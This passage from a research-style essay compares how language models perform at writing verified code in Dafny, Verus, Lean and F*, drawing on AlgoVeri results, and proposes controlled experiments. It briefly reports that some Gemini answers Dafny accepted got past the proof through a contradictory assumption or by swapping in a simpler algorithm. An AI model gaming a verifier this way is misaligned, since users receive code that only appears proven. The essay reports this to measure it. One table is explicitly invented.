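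Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, therefore had experts write matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms and data structures. The models could revise their answers after each error. If the verifier accepted an answer, a language model then judged whether it implemented the requested algorithm. These are the percentages that passed both checks:

| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
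|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 30.5 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

On the same problems, the stronger models still do much better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean. Gemini solved 31 problems in Dafny, 19 in Verus and 6 in Lean. The choice of language therefore affects how well a model does. Z3 alone can't explain the difference, because Dafny and Verus both use it.

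The judge made a larger difference in Dafny than elsewhere. Dafny accepted Gemini's answers to 43 problems, but the judge rejected 12 of them. Some used a contradictory assumption to bypass the proof, and others replaced the algorithm with a simpler one. In Verus, the judge rejected only one accepted answer. Counting every answer the verifiers accepted would have exaggerated Dafny's lead.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at why Gemini's attempts failed. In Dafny, it corrected its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the rest on the proof, but in Verus those errors continued through all 15 rounds. Verus programs must follow Rust's rules as well as the verifier's, and they use machine integers, which can overflow, whereas Dafny's integers can be any size. In Lean, Gemini often cited lemmas that don't exist.

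Some differences remain even when the specifications match. To keep the statements parallel, the experts avoided recursive definitions, even though these might have suited Lean better. Lean's low score may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar style of specification. The benchmark is also so small that one problem is worth 1.3 percentage points.

F* shares features with Dafny, Lean and Verus, so its place on this scale is unclear. Like Dafny, it has integers of any size and sends most of its proofs to Z3. It also has dependent types and a large library of named lemmas, as Lean does, and the most common error of GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models in F* resembles the made-up names in Lean. Pulse code, like Verus code, has to track who owns each piece of memory. These facts could support predicting a score near Dafny's or one near Lean's, and no experiment has tested either prediction.

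### Separating the task from the language

The best-supported explanation of the published gap is the difference in tasks. Even within Dafny, Opus 4.1 scored 22 points lower when it also had to write the program. Progress in the models is almost as well supported, since researchers have measured it on the same 782 programs, and it matters most when comparing an F* score from 2024 with a Dafny score from 2026. Error messages have the next best support. They clearly help current models, but they probably explain less of the original gap because the models of 2024 used them poorly.

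The languages themselves probably contribute as well. AlgoVeri shows that the choice of language can have a large effect, but it covers only Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny's automatic induction is the most specific candidate, because it removes a step that an F* author has to write, but nobody has measured how much it affects scores. There is weaker evidence that F*'s more advanced types or less familiar syntax lower its scores. A shortage of F* code is the least convincing explanation of the 2024 gap.

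A direct test would use the same specifications in F* and Dafny and set two tasks in each language: restoring a missing proof and writing the whole definition. The same model would attempt all four versions, with the same number of attempts and the same access to errors and libraries. Suppose that it achieved these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Restore the proof | Write everything |
|---|---|---|
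| Dafny | 85% | 55% |
| F* | 70% | 40% |

Comparing only DafnyBench-style results for Dafny with whole definitions in F* would give a gap of 45 points. In the full table, 30 of these points come from the task and 15 from the language. In a real experiment the two effects might not simply add, for example if F* were harder only when the model had to find lemmas, but the four scores would show that too.

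Researchers could also test individual explanations. The marker `{:induction false}` turns off automatic induction for a Dafny lemma, so running the same Dafny problems with and without automatic induction would measure its effect. Fine-tuning one open model on equal amounts of F* and Dafny, with solutions to the same problems, would test the effect of training data. Researchers should also report results with and without the problems that each solver handles without help, because these problems may differ between the two languages.

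Much of the material already exists. AlgoVeri has matched specifications for textbook algorithms in Dafny, and AutoCLRS has F* and Pulse specifications for similar algorithms. Experts would have to align the two sets and decide whether each F* version should use a recursive function or a Pulse loop. They would also need some new problems, because the AutoCLRS solutions are public and a recent model may have been trained on them.
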